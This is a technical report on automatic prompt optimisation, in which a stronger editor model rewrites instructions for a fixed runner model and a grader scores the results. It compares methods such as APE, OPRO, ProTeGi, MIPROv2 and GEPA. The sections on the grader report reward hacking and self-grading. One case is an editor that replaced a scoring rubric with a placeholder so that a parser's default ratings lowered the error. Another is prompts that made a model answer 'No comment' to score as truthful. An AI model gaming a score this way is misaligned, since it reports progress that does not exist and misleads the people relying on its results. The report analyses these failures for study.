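# Automatic prompt optimisation by a stronger model for a fixed weaker one, and the risks of self-grading

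## The three roles: editor, runner and grader

Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to rewrite a language model's instructions so that the model does a task better. In the form this report covers, a second language model, often a stronger one, reads the first model's mistakes and proposes new instructions, and a score determines whether they replace the old ones. The model that does the task stays the same throughout.

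A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The prompt is the text that a developer or user places before the material to work on. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, divide the prompt into an instruction, which states the task, and optional examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A model is frozen if its weights stay the same throughout the optimisation.

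A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because its output also depends on the input, including the prompt. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that small changes in wording, order or formatting can shift performance a good deal. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a prompt search in reverse, looking for instructions that make a model worse. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a plain instruction. With the same weights, GPT-5 Mini's success rate on thirty competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its responses now ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting rule instead of a number.

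### Who does what

The runner is the frozen model that carries out the task. The editor is the model that proposes new instructions for the runner, and the grader scores the runner's output. The literature has no settled names for these roles. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) calls the runner an executor and the editor an optimizer. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) calls them a solver and an optimizer, and *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) calls them a task model and a proposal model.

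The usual reason for giving the editing to a stronger model is that the editor writes only one revision per round, while the runner has to work through every example under every candidate prompt. Biddulph and Carroll used a modest open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as runner, so they could afford GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as editors. Mitra and Mahmud called their editor, GPT-5, at most three times in a run. One model can also fill two of the roles. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini both did the task and rewrote its own instructions.

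The grader can be a language model, a program or a person. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists these grading methods: accuracy against known answers, scores from a separately trained reward model, feedback from a language model, and human feedback. For code, the grader can be a program that runs tests. A language model used as a grader is called an LLM judge, and it usually works from a written marking scheme (a rubric). People use one when the output is free text and no answer key can settle whether it is good.

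### Three sets of examples and one objective

One run of the runner on one example under one candidate prompt is a rollout. The examples themselves fall into three sets:

- The training set holds the examples whose failures the editor may read.
- The validation set serves to choose between candidate prompts.
- The holdout set, which most papers call the test set, stays untouched until the search is over.

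Researchers differ on how much of the validation set the optimiser may see. Agrawal and colleagues let it use validation scores but restrict its access to the examples. Mitra and Mahmud show their editor every validation example that its last edit fixed or broke, so they use validation accuracy only for tuning. The editor must not see the holdout set, however. In a side experiment on deciding whether courtroom statements count as hearsay, Mitra and Mahmud ran an earlier version of their tool with 64 holdout examples. The starting prompt got 44 right. The optimised prompt got 47 right (73.4%) when the editor had not seen those examples and 61 (95.3%) when it had. The higher score is very weak evidence of how the prompt would do on new statements.

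Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its reference answer, $p$ for the prompt and $\theta$ for the runner's weights. The runner's output is then $f(x; p, \theta)$, and the grader $\mu$ turns that output into a number, say between 0 and 1. Over $n$ examples, the search looks for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu\big(f(x_i;\, p, \theta),\, y_i\big), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

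This formula selects the prompt with the highest average grade and leaves the weights unchanged. Jain and Chowdhary state nearly the same formula. Agrawal and colleagues start from a more general version that maximises over prompts and weights together, and they cap the number of rollouts because each one takes time and costs money. They also maximise the expected grade over the whole distribution of tasks, which the average over $n$ examples only estimates.

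A prompt of fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take $10^{250}$ forms, so Ramnath and colleagues call exact optimisation intractable. Practical methods instead generate a few candidates, score them, keep the promising ones and repeat.

### One round on ten tickets

Suppose a software company wants to sort support tickets into three queues. A small, cheap model is the runner. The seed prompt, the instruction that the search starts from, is "Sort this ticket into billing, technical or account." The training set holds ten tickets that staff have already sorted, and their decisions are the answer key. The runner scores 1 on a ticket if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

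The runner sorts six of the ten tickets correctly, so the seed prompt scores 0.6. The editor now receives the prompt and the four failures, each with the runner's answer beside the right one. Two of the failures have little in common, but the other two both involve payments. One customer writes that an error code appears at payment, and another that the checkout page crashes after they enter the card number. The runner sent both tickets to technical, which is a fair reading of the words. Staff had put them in billing because the billing team at this company handles every failed payment, which the seed prompt doesn't mention.

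The editor adds a rule: "Send any ticket about a payment that did not go through to billing, even if the customer reports an error or a crash." The runner sorts the same ten tickets again. Both payment tickets now go to billing, the six tickets it got right before are still right, and the score is 0.8. The loop then tests the new prompt on twenty validation tickets. Suppose the seed prompt got twelve of those right and the new one gets fourteen. The loop keeps the new prompt, and the next round starts from it and the two tickets of the original ten that are still wrong.

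The editor could also have reached 0.8 by writing that tickets with this particular error code, and tickets about a crashing checkout page, belong in billing. That would have been worse, because such a rule fits two tickets and helps with few others. To guard against this, Mitra and Mahmud tell the editor not to reuse the scenario of any example it has seen, even with the names changed.

Real edits are rarely as clean as the invented one. On the hearsay task, the task section of the seed prompt was also a single line, and GPT-5 expanded it into a six-step decision procedure. With GPT-4.1 Mini as runner, validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 holdout statements, the new prompt corrected seven wrong answers but made six right ones wrong, a net gain of one.

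DSPy's *Tutorial* on labelling messages to a facilities-maintenance company is the closest real counterpart to the ticket example (DSPy is a framework for building programs out of language-model calls). The runner, GPT-4.1 nano, assigns each message an urgency, a sentiment and a set of categories. An answer key serves as the grader, and GPT-5 is the editor. Of the 200 messages, 66 are for training, 66 for validation and 68 held out. Before any editing, the program scores 75.4% on the held-out messages. GPT-5's first proposal replaced a one-line instruction on urgency with a page of sensible criteria about safety, disruption and deadlines. The score on that round's three messages stayed at 2.27 out of 3, and the optimiser discarded the proposal. The next proposal, for sentiment, offered the runner five labels where the task allows three, and it did not change the score either. Both proposals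 read well, but that is no evidence that an instruction works.

### Why not change the model instead

Fine-tuning addresses the same problem by changing $\theta$ through further training on examples or rewards. Adding worked examples to the prompt leaves $\theta$ unchanged, as prompt optimisation does, but it gives the runner solved cases where an editor would state a rule. In the ticket task, that would mean pasting in the two payment tickets with the correct queue beside each. Some optimisers use both rules and examples. Tuning a "soft" prompt also leaves the model unchanged, but it adjusts a string of numbers in the model's internal representation of text, usually by following gradients. This generally requires access to the model's internals, and a person can't read the result.

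Many developers rent a model over the internet and have no access to its weights. They can send it text, but the provider decides whether they can fine-tune it. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs either. One reason it gave, in an email to developers that the software company Tessl quotes, was that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

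The cost argument has decent support. Mitra and Mahmud logged between $0.21 and $4.80 of model usage for each configuration they tested. Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning, which fine-tunes a model using rewards, needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runner calls as their prompt search before it levelled off. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. Prompt search averaged 54.9 points after about 3,900 rollouts, while reinforcement learning averaged 48.9 after 24,000. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32, so changing the instructions does not always improve results as much as changing the weights.

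The result is also text, so anyone can read the payment rule, disagree with it and delete it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a team can keep versions of a prompt and roll back to an earlier one. Wahi also cautions that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does almost nothing. People can therefore read a prompt, as they could the sentence about honey, without being able to predict its effect.

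### Why the grader matters most

The objective uses $\mu$ as a stand-in for what a user would call good. The loop has no other information about quality, so it keeps prompt changes that raise $\mu$ and discards the rest. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* presents it as an advantage that the optimiser "selects for what the metric rewards", but this includes anything the metric rewards by mistake.

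*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from an early prototype. The runner's task was to rate codebases from 1 to 5, and the grader measured how far its ratings fell from a set of reference ratings. The editor proposed replacing the runner's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without the rubric, the runner returned prose that contained no ratings. The software that read its output found none and silently filled in a 3 everywhere. A flat 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the runner's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a proposed edit enters the live prompt, therefore accepted the placeholder. The grading used only a parser and subtraction, so this kind of failure can occur without a language model as the grader.

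The grader's score is a proxy for task quality, which is what the user wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reducing a rich goal to a number gives quite different behaviours the same score, so the score can stay high while real usefulness drops. Some grader errors are harmless. A grader that adds ten points to every output still ranks the outputs correctly, so the search still goes in the right direction, as Wahi observes of constant errors in general. The dangerous errors are those that favour some behaviour the editor can bring about.

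Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy score without improving task quality, or while lowering it. Biddulph and Carroll define it more narrowly, counting only cases in which quality falls. The wider definition suits prompt optimisation better, because an edit that only raises the grader's score still takes up space in the prompt and is still reported as progress. Suppose the ticket company replaces its answer key with an LLM judge that reads the runner's explanation of each choice and gives higher scores to explanations that mention company policy. An edit that tells the runner to cite policy every time will raise the score, even though every ticket still goes to the same queue as before.

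In self-grading, the model that proposes an edit also helps decide whether the edit is good. An obvious case is asking the editor whether its new prompt is better than the old one. Self-grading can also result from an ordinary choice of models. Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to write the edits on all five of their benchmarks, and on one of them, a privacy task, GPT-5 also scored the quality of the final answers. The term refers only to how the roles are assigned. Experiments can test separately for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others.

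## How the editor searches for a better prompt

In the ticket example, the editor read four failures and wrote one new rule, and the loop kept the new prompt because it scored better on the validation tickets. Published methods vary these steps. Some editors never see a failure, and some write every candidate before the runner tries any. Some loops keep a pool of prompts instead of only the current best. Most of these ideas date from 2022 to 2024, and GEPA, from 2025, combines several of them.

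### Sampling and selection: APE

The simplest approach is to have the editor write many prompts and keep the best one. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) called their version Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. It needs no seed prompt. Instead, the editor gets a few inputs with their correct outputs (five pairs in the main experiments) and a request to infer the instruction behind them. Given five tickets and their queues, it might write "Name the department that should handle this message". APE repeats the request until it has fifty candidates, which differ because the editor's output is partly random.

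APE then tests the fifty prompts on the runner. Scoring them all on the full training set would use most of the computation on bad prompts, so APE first scores each one on a small random subset and drops the low scorers. It tests the survivors on a fresh subset, updates their average scores, and drops the lowest again, repeating this until only a few remain. It then scores those on the whole training set and picks the best. The score is usually the share of right answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried the probability that the runner assigns to the right answer, which can separate two poor prompts that both have zero accuracy, but accuracy agreed better with test results.

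None of these scores reach the editor. In an optional step, the editor rewords the surviving prompts, but the quality of the candidates levelled off after about three rounds and the top prompt tended to stay the same, so the default version omits this step. Elimination also depends only on the score, so it can keep prompts that produce answers of little use. In a search for instructions that would make a model's answers more truthful, some of the best-scoring ones had the model reply "No comment", which is never false.

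### A history of scores: OPRO

Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO) does send the scores back. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, built it around a meta-prompt, the prompt that the editor itself receives. OPRO's meta-prompt contains:

- the twenty best instructions so far, each with its training score, in ascending order;
- three examples of the task, with a marker where the new instruction will go;
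- a request for an instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

For the ticket sorter, the history might show "Sort this ticket" with a score of 58 and "Sort this ticket by the team that will fix it" with 66, and the editor would try to continue the trend. At each step, the loop sends the same meta-prompt eight times to get eight new instructions. The runner tries each one on the training examples, and the loop adds the scores to the history. The loop also draws three new task examples at each step so that the instructions don't fit any of them too closely. It stops after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the editor can no longer beat its best score.

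A high sampling temperature makes the editor's word choices more random, so it writes instructions unlike the old ones, while a low temperature produces small adjustments. Asking for eight instructions at once makes the search steadier, because a few poor prompts in the history can make the next ones worse, especially early in the search.

The editor in OPRO receives a score for each wording but not the runner's answers, so it has no direct evidence of why one wording scored eight points higher than another. This may be why many of the winning instructions are short and general. The best one for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

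Yang and colleagues chose the model that writes instructions, which they called the optimizer, separately from the model that follows them, which they called the scorer. The name "scorer" is misleading because that model produces the answers, which are then graded against an answer key. In one pairing, GPT-4 wrote instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L.

Their results also show why the search has to use the runner that will eventually get the prompt. APE had earlier found a sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". With it, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 43.0% on GSM8K, compared with 40.7% for the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step". With PaLM 2-L as runner, APE's sentence scored 58.8% and the well-known phrase 71.8%.

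### Critique of failures: ProTeGi and TextGrad

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, gave the editor the mistakes themselves. Their method, ProTeGi, separates the diagnosis from the repair:

1. The runner answers a minibatch (a small random batch) of 64 training examples, and the loop collects the wrong answers.
2. The editor gets the current prompt and four of the errors, and describes what in the prompt could have caused them. It writes four such critiques for each group of four errors.
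3. In a separate request, the editor gets one critique along with the prompt and the errors, and writes a new prompt that fixes the problem.
4. The loop also asks for two paraphrases of each new prompt, in case another wording works better.

On the ticket task, a critique might be that the prompt does not explain who handles a payment that fails for a technical reason, and the editor would write the payment rule in response. Each group of errors yields four edited prompts and eight paraphrases. The loop then picks eight candidates at random from all the prompts generated from the same parent.

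Pryzant and colleagues call the critique a textual "gradient". In neural network training, the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The critique likewise describes what makes the prompt worse, and the edit moves away from it. Unlike a computed gradient, which guarantees an improvement if the step is small enough, a critique is one model's guess about why a model failed, and the edit based on it may not improve the prompt. ProTeGi therefore generates many edits and tests them.

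It keeps four prompts from one round to the next, a procedure known as beam search. Four parents with eight candidates each make 32 prompts competing for four places. To choose among them cheaply, ProTeGi borrows from the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Under one of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried, called UCB, the next test goes to the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

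$$Q(p) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}.$$

Here $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples the runner has answered with it, $t$ is the number of tests so far across all prompts, and $c$ sets how strongly the rule favours prompts with few tests. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and, after 50 tests, one prompt has averaged 0.80 over 40 examples and another 0.75 over 10. The formula gives 0.96 for the first prompt and 1.06 for the second, so the second gets the next test. Ten examples are too few to rule out that it is better. Each candidate gets between 12 and 50 tests on average, depending on the budget, and the search runs for six rounds.

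ProTeGi criticises a single prompt. *TextGrad* (2024) extends the idea to systems that link several model calls. Suppose one call summarises each ticket and another picks the queue from the summary. If the queue is wrong, a critic model first comments on that answer. It then comments on the summary, considering how the answer came from it, and uses those comments to criticise the prompt that produced the summary. A piece of text used in several later steps gets a comment from each of them. This order copies backpropagation, which computes a neural network's gradients from its output back to its input. According to Agrawal and colleagues, TextGrad then continues from the best-scoring version so far.

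An edit meant to repair one part of a prompt can damage another. Two methods from 2026 try to prevent this by dividing the prompt into fixed sections. *Modular Prompt Optimization* uses a critic to suggest improvements to each section separately, adds them to the text, and then uses another model call to remove duplicates. In its formula, the critic's only input is the prompt, with no failed examples, and the procedure has no step that rejects a bad addition.

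*From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) restricts the editor more. The editor is given the five training examples with the best scores and the five with the worst, and marks which sections of the prompt seem to help and which seem to hurt. It then writes five candidates that leave the helpful sections unchanged. The best candidate replaces the current prompt only if it raises the validation score. If two candidates tie, the method chooses the one with the smaller change.

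### Instructions and examples together: MIPROv2

The methods so far change the instruction, but the best instruction may also depend on which worked examples, or demonstrations, accompany it. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which searches over both at once. MIPRO is designed for programs with several model calls, or modules, where only the final output is graded and the intermediate steps have no labels. MIPROv2 is the version in wide use.

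The first stage collects demonstrations. The program runs on training inputs, and whenever the final output scores above a threshold, the loop saves each module's input and output. In a two-step ticket program, a correctly sorted ticket would supply one example of a good summary and one of a good queue choice. This assumes that a right answer came from good intermediate steps, which won't always be true. The runner usually produces its own demonstrations, but on two harder tasks Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce them.

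In the second stage, the editor writes several instructions for each module. It is given a summary of the training data, a summary of the program and some of the saved demonstrations. This background helped on two question-answering and fact-checking tasks and seemed to hurt on a logic task. The editor, GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments, isn't shown the failures of the runner, Llama-3-8B, but it can still correct some mistakes in the seed prompt. One seed prompt for classifying irises had "versicolour" where the answer key had "versicolor", and the optimiser helped to correct this.

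The last stage searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations to choose from. With those options for each module, a two-module program has $18^4$, or 104,976, possible combinations, far too many to test. The loop therefore uses Bayesian optimisation. It builds a statistical model of which choices tend to go with high scores, tries a promising combination on a random minibatch, and updates the model with the result. Periodically, it takes the combination with the best average minibatch score and tests it on the full set of examples. The fully tested combination with the highest score becomes the final program.

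MIPRO uses a statistical model, rather than the editor, to attribute good or bad scores to individual modules. But the editor finishes writing instructions before scoring begins. As Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge, the search can therefore only recombine the instructions it already has and cannot use the scores to improve them.

### GEPA: reflection with a pool of prompts

Agrawal and colleagues presented GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Like ProTeGi, it has the editor read failures, and like MIPRO, it handles programs with several modules. Unlike both, it keeps a pool of every prompt that passes a small test. The next edit can start from any prompt in the pool that does best on at least one validation example.

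The pool starts with the seed prompt and its score on each validation example. GEPA then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The loop samples one prompt from the pool, favouring those that lead on many validation examples.
2. **Run a small batch.** The runner answers three training examples with the parent prompt. The loop records the traces, meaning everything the runner read and wrote along the way, including its reasoning and any use of tools.
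3. **Collect feedback.** The grader returns a score for each example and, where possible, an explanation in words.
4. **Reflect and rewrite.** The editor reads the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new instruction. If the program has several modules, it rewrites one, and the loop takes the modules in turn.
5. **Run the same batch again.** The runner answers the same three examples with the new prompt. If the average score has not improved, the loop discards the prompt.
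6. **Score on the validation set.** A prompt that did improve joins the pool, and the runner tries it on every validation example.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The written feedback in step 3 gives the editor far more information than OPRO's list of scores. Many graders produce useful text and then discard it. A program that tests code, for instance, receives the compiler's error message before it records a zero. GEPA passes that message to the editor. In Agrawal and colleagues' question-answering task, the feedback lists the documents the system should have found but didn't. In a task on following precise instructions, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke. People can also add explanations. On the ticket task, a staff member might note in the answer key that the billing team handles all failed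 payments, so the editor would no longer have to infer the rule from two examples.

GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the editor to work out a detailed description of the task, and to record any general strategy that worked and any specialised facts it comes across, since the runner may not have those facts later. The resulting prompts read like a manual. For the second search in a question-answering system, the seed prompt was one line naming the inputs and the output. The final prompt explains that the first search usually covers only one of the question's subjects, and that the new query should target what is missing. It also suggests a query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which the editor apparently copied from a training question.

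The number of examples the editor reads is adjustable. Biddulph and Carroll showed their editors ten at a time, each with the runner's response and its reward. In some runs the editor also saw a teacher model's response and its reward.

Running the same three examples before and after the edit makes the comparison fairer, because neither prompt can benefit from an easier batch. But three examples are very few. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the runner gets each example right half the time, independently on each attempt. The new prompt will still beat the old one in 22 cases out of 64, or about a third of the time. The editor has also just read these three examples, so an edit that memorises them will pass. The small batch takes few runs and throws out edits with no visible benefit, but some bad prompts will get through. The validation scores don't remove these from the pool, but they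 prevent a prompt that leads on no validation example from becoming a parent.

Validation uses most of the rollouts. On the question-answering task with Qwen3 8B as both runner and editor, Agrawal and colleagues made 64 editor calls and used 6,871 rollouts. Running three examples twice for each edit accounts for at most 384 of these, and nearly all the rest were used to test accepted prompts on 300 validation questions. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) points to another inefficiency. If the parent prompt gets its whole small batch right, those rollouts show the editor nothing to improve.

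### Choosing the parent from the Pareto frontier

An obvious way to choose a parent would be to take the prompt with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck. In one run, the search found a single improvement at the start, tried again and again to refine it, and used up its budget without getting any further. GEPA instead looks at which prompt is best on each validation task. Suppose there are four tasks, with scores between 0 and 1, and three prompts in the pool:

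| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks led | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.625 | 3 | 3/4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.9** | 0.600 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |

GEPA takes the best score on each task and lists the prompts that achieve it. A leads on the first three tasks and B on the fourth. The chance that prompt $k$ becomes the parent is

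$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j},$$

where $f_k$ is the number of tasks on which it leads. A therefore gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4. C gets nothing, although its average equals A's and beats B's.

The argument for this rule is that B must contain something useful about task 4 that A lacks. That information would be lost if the editor always worked from the prompt with the best average. C is decent at every task, but A or B is better at each one. The drawback of the rule is that the editor never builds on a good all-rounder.

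But C is still in the pool. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which restates the procedure, specifies that dropping a prompt at this stage affects only the choice of parent. If the search ended here, A and C would tie for the highest average. If C had scored 0.7 on task 4, its average would be 0.65 and GEPA would return it as the final prompt, even though the editor had never tried to improve it.

To handle ties, GEPA removes dominated prompts before it counts. Suppose a fourth prompt, D, scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. It ties with A on task 1, but A dominates D because A is at least as good on every task and better on three, so GEPA removes D. If D had scored 0.3 on task 4, neither A nor B would dominate it. Task 1 would then count for both A and D, and the chances would be 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and D.

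In economics and engineering, the Pareto frontier usually means the set of options that no other option dominates. C belongs to that frontier because it beats A on task 4 and B on tasks 1 and 2. GEPA's rule is narrower, because a prompt must also be the best on at least one task. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) uses the usual definition in a search modelled on GEPA, and samples parents in proportion to their average scores. A and C would then each have a 34% chance of being chosen and B 32%, so the search would spread its effort much more evenly than under GEPA's rule.

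The difference disappears when the grader only marks answers right or wrong. Every prompt that sorts a ticket correctly then ties for the best score on it, so an all-rounder like C would share the top score on every ticket it gets right. Under the published rule, C would drop out only if another prompt got all the same tickets right and at least one more.

### Merging prompts and other changes to the loop

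The "genetic" part of GEPA's name refers to its family tree of prompts, in which each new prompt inherits its parent's text. For programs with more than one module, an optional step called merge combines two branches of the tree. If one branch has improved the module that summarises tickets and another has improved the module that picks the queue, merge builds a program with both improved modules, without calling the editor. The two programs must share an ancestor, neither can descend from the other, and neither can have a lower average score than the ancestor. Such pairs are rare, and Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges in a run.

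Work from the autumn of 2026 changes how many edits the loop tries and what information it keeps. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, the weaker model answers twenty training examples using the parent prompt, and the editor writes five new prompts, each from a different group of three answers. In most versions of the search, the loop compares each new prompt with the parent on the three examples it was written from. Only the highest-scoring new prompt can go on to full validation, and only if it beats the parent, so the five edits need at most one validation run.

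*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares GEPA, which keeps a pool of instruction documents, with SkillOpt, which keeps only one. SkillOpt's editor can add, delete or replace passages, up to a fixed number of edits per step, whereas ProTeGi lets the editor decide how much to change. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if the edited document beats the best score so far on a held-out selection set. It records rejected edits in a list to discourage the editor from proposing them again. GEPA keeps no such list and can propose the same failed edit twice.

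The editor can revise the program around the runner as well as its prompt. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to whole software agents, including their code. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the best version of one agent included changes to how it runs shell commands.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods by what a user has to supply and pay for. "Labels" means known correct answers. The figures for APE, OPRO and ProTeGi are estimates from their published settings. The OPRO estimate assumes about 260 training problems, 3.5% of GSM8K's training set. The number of rollouts for MIPROv2 and both figures for GEPA come from Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, where GEPA and TextGrad had roughly the same budget as MIPROv2.

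| Method | Labels | Written feedback | Rollouts | Editor calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Yes; the editor also reads them | None | At most about 50 per training example | About 50 |
| OPRO | Yes | None; scores only | About 2,100 per step, or some 300,000 over 150 steps | 8 per step, or 1,200 over 150 steps |
| ProTeGi | Yes, to identify errors | The editor writes its own critiques | Roughly 3,400 to 9,700 | Up to 16 for each group of four errors |
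| TextGrad | Only if the grader uses them | Essential; a critic model writes it | Similar to MIPROv2 | One for each link between steps, plus the rewriting |
| MIPROv2 | Only if the grader uses them | None | 2,270 to 6,926 | About 18 per module, plus the summaries |
| GEPA | Only if the grader uses them | Optional, but the method relies on it for detail | 1,839 to 7,051 | 17 to 92 |

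## Whether a stronger editor or a more elaborate search produces the gains

GEPA combines an editor that reads failures, a pool of prompts, a rule for choosing parents and a validation set for picking the winner. A good overall score doesn't show which part produced the gain. This matters to anyone paying for such a loop, because a stronger editor costs more per call and a more elaborate search needs more rollouts. Most of the gain might instead come from writing several decent prompts and testing them, which would be cheaper.

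### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires the system to find every article that bears on a claim. IFBench checks whether answers obey exact constraints, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a trusted model has to get help from an outside model without passing on the user's personal details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math contain mathematics problems. The runners were Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, and each served as its own editor, so no stronger model wrote any of the prompts.

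The table gives test scores out of 100. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in the comparison, samples a group of answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, seed prompt | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, seed prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
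| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| **Average** | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

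GEPA averages 6 points higher than GRPO on Qwen3 8B, and Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But nobody could have known at that point that GEPA would find no better prompt, and its search continued to 3,593 rollouts. Over the full runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

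Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from two tasks. GEPA was ahead by 19 points on HotpotQA and nearly 14 on HoVer, while its lead on the other four averaged less than one point. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's editor reads a list of the documents the system failed to find, whereas GRPO gets only a number. The comparison therefore tests richer information as well as a different way of learning.

The paper's abstract also reports that GEPA led MIPROv2 by 12 points on AIME-2025, which is the Qwen3 8B result (32 against 20). The seed prompt scored 27.3, so MIPROv2's prompt did worse than no optimisation, and GEPA's gain over the seed was under five points. The exam has only thirty problems, each attempted five times, and one problem is worth 3.3 points. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 was 8 points. The averages over all six tasks are stronger evidence. GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 7 points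 with Qwen3 8B and by about 6.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini, using nearly equal numbers of rollouts.

The design of the search seems to matter. In one experiment with Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which prompt to edit next. The seed prompts averaged 48.8 across four tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average to 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always editing the best prompt so far and 54.0 for keeping a beam of four prompts, as ProTeGi does.

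A more elaborate search did not always help, though. The merge step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two. On IFBench, Qwen3 8B fell from 38.6 to 28.2, well below its score with the seed prompt.

### Sampling prompts and keeping the best

Agrawal and colleagues left the simplest search out of their comparison. In that search, the editor writes many prompts and the loop keeps the best one. Chen (2026) tested it in *Simplicity Goes Far*, using a stripped-down version of APE. In each round, the editor writes a prompt from a few newly drawn random training examples, and the runner tries that prompt on a fixed sample of 15 to 50 validation examples. The loop keeps the prompt if it beats the best score so far. The editor never sees failures, scores or earlier prompts.

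Chen ran this search on the same six tasks, reran GEPA for comparison, and again used each runner as its own editor. These are the results with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Task | Seed prompt | GEPA | Sampling | GEPA's rollouts | Sampling's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
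| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| **Average** | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

Sampling tied with GEPA, both scoring 11 points above the seed prompts, but used 55% fewer rollouts. It cost an average of $7.70, including the final test, which was 32% less than GEPA's $11.34. The average scores were also close with Qwen3 8B, at 62.1 for sampling and 62.5 for GEPA. Each model wrote its own prompts, so a gain of 11 points evidently doesn't require a stronger editor or any analysis of failures.

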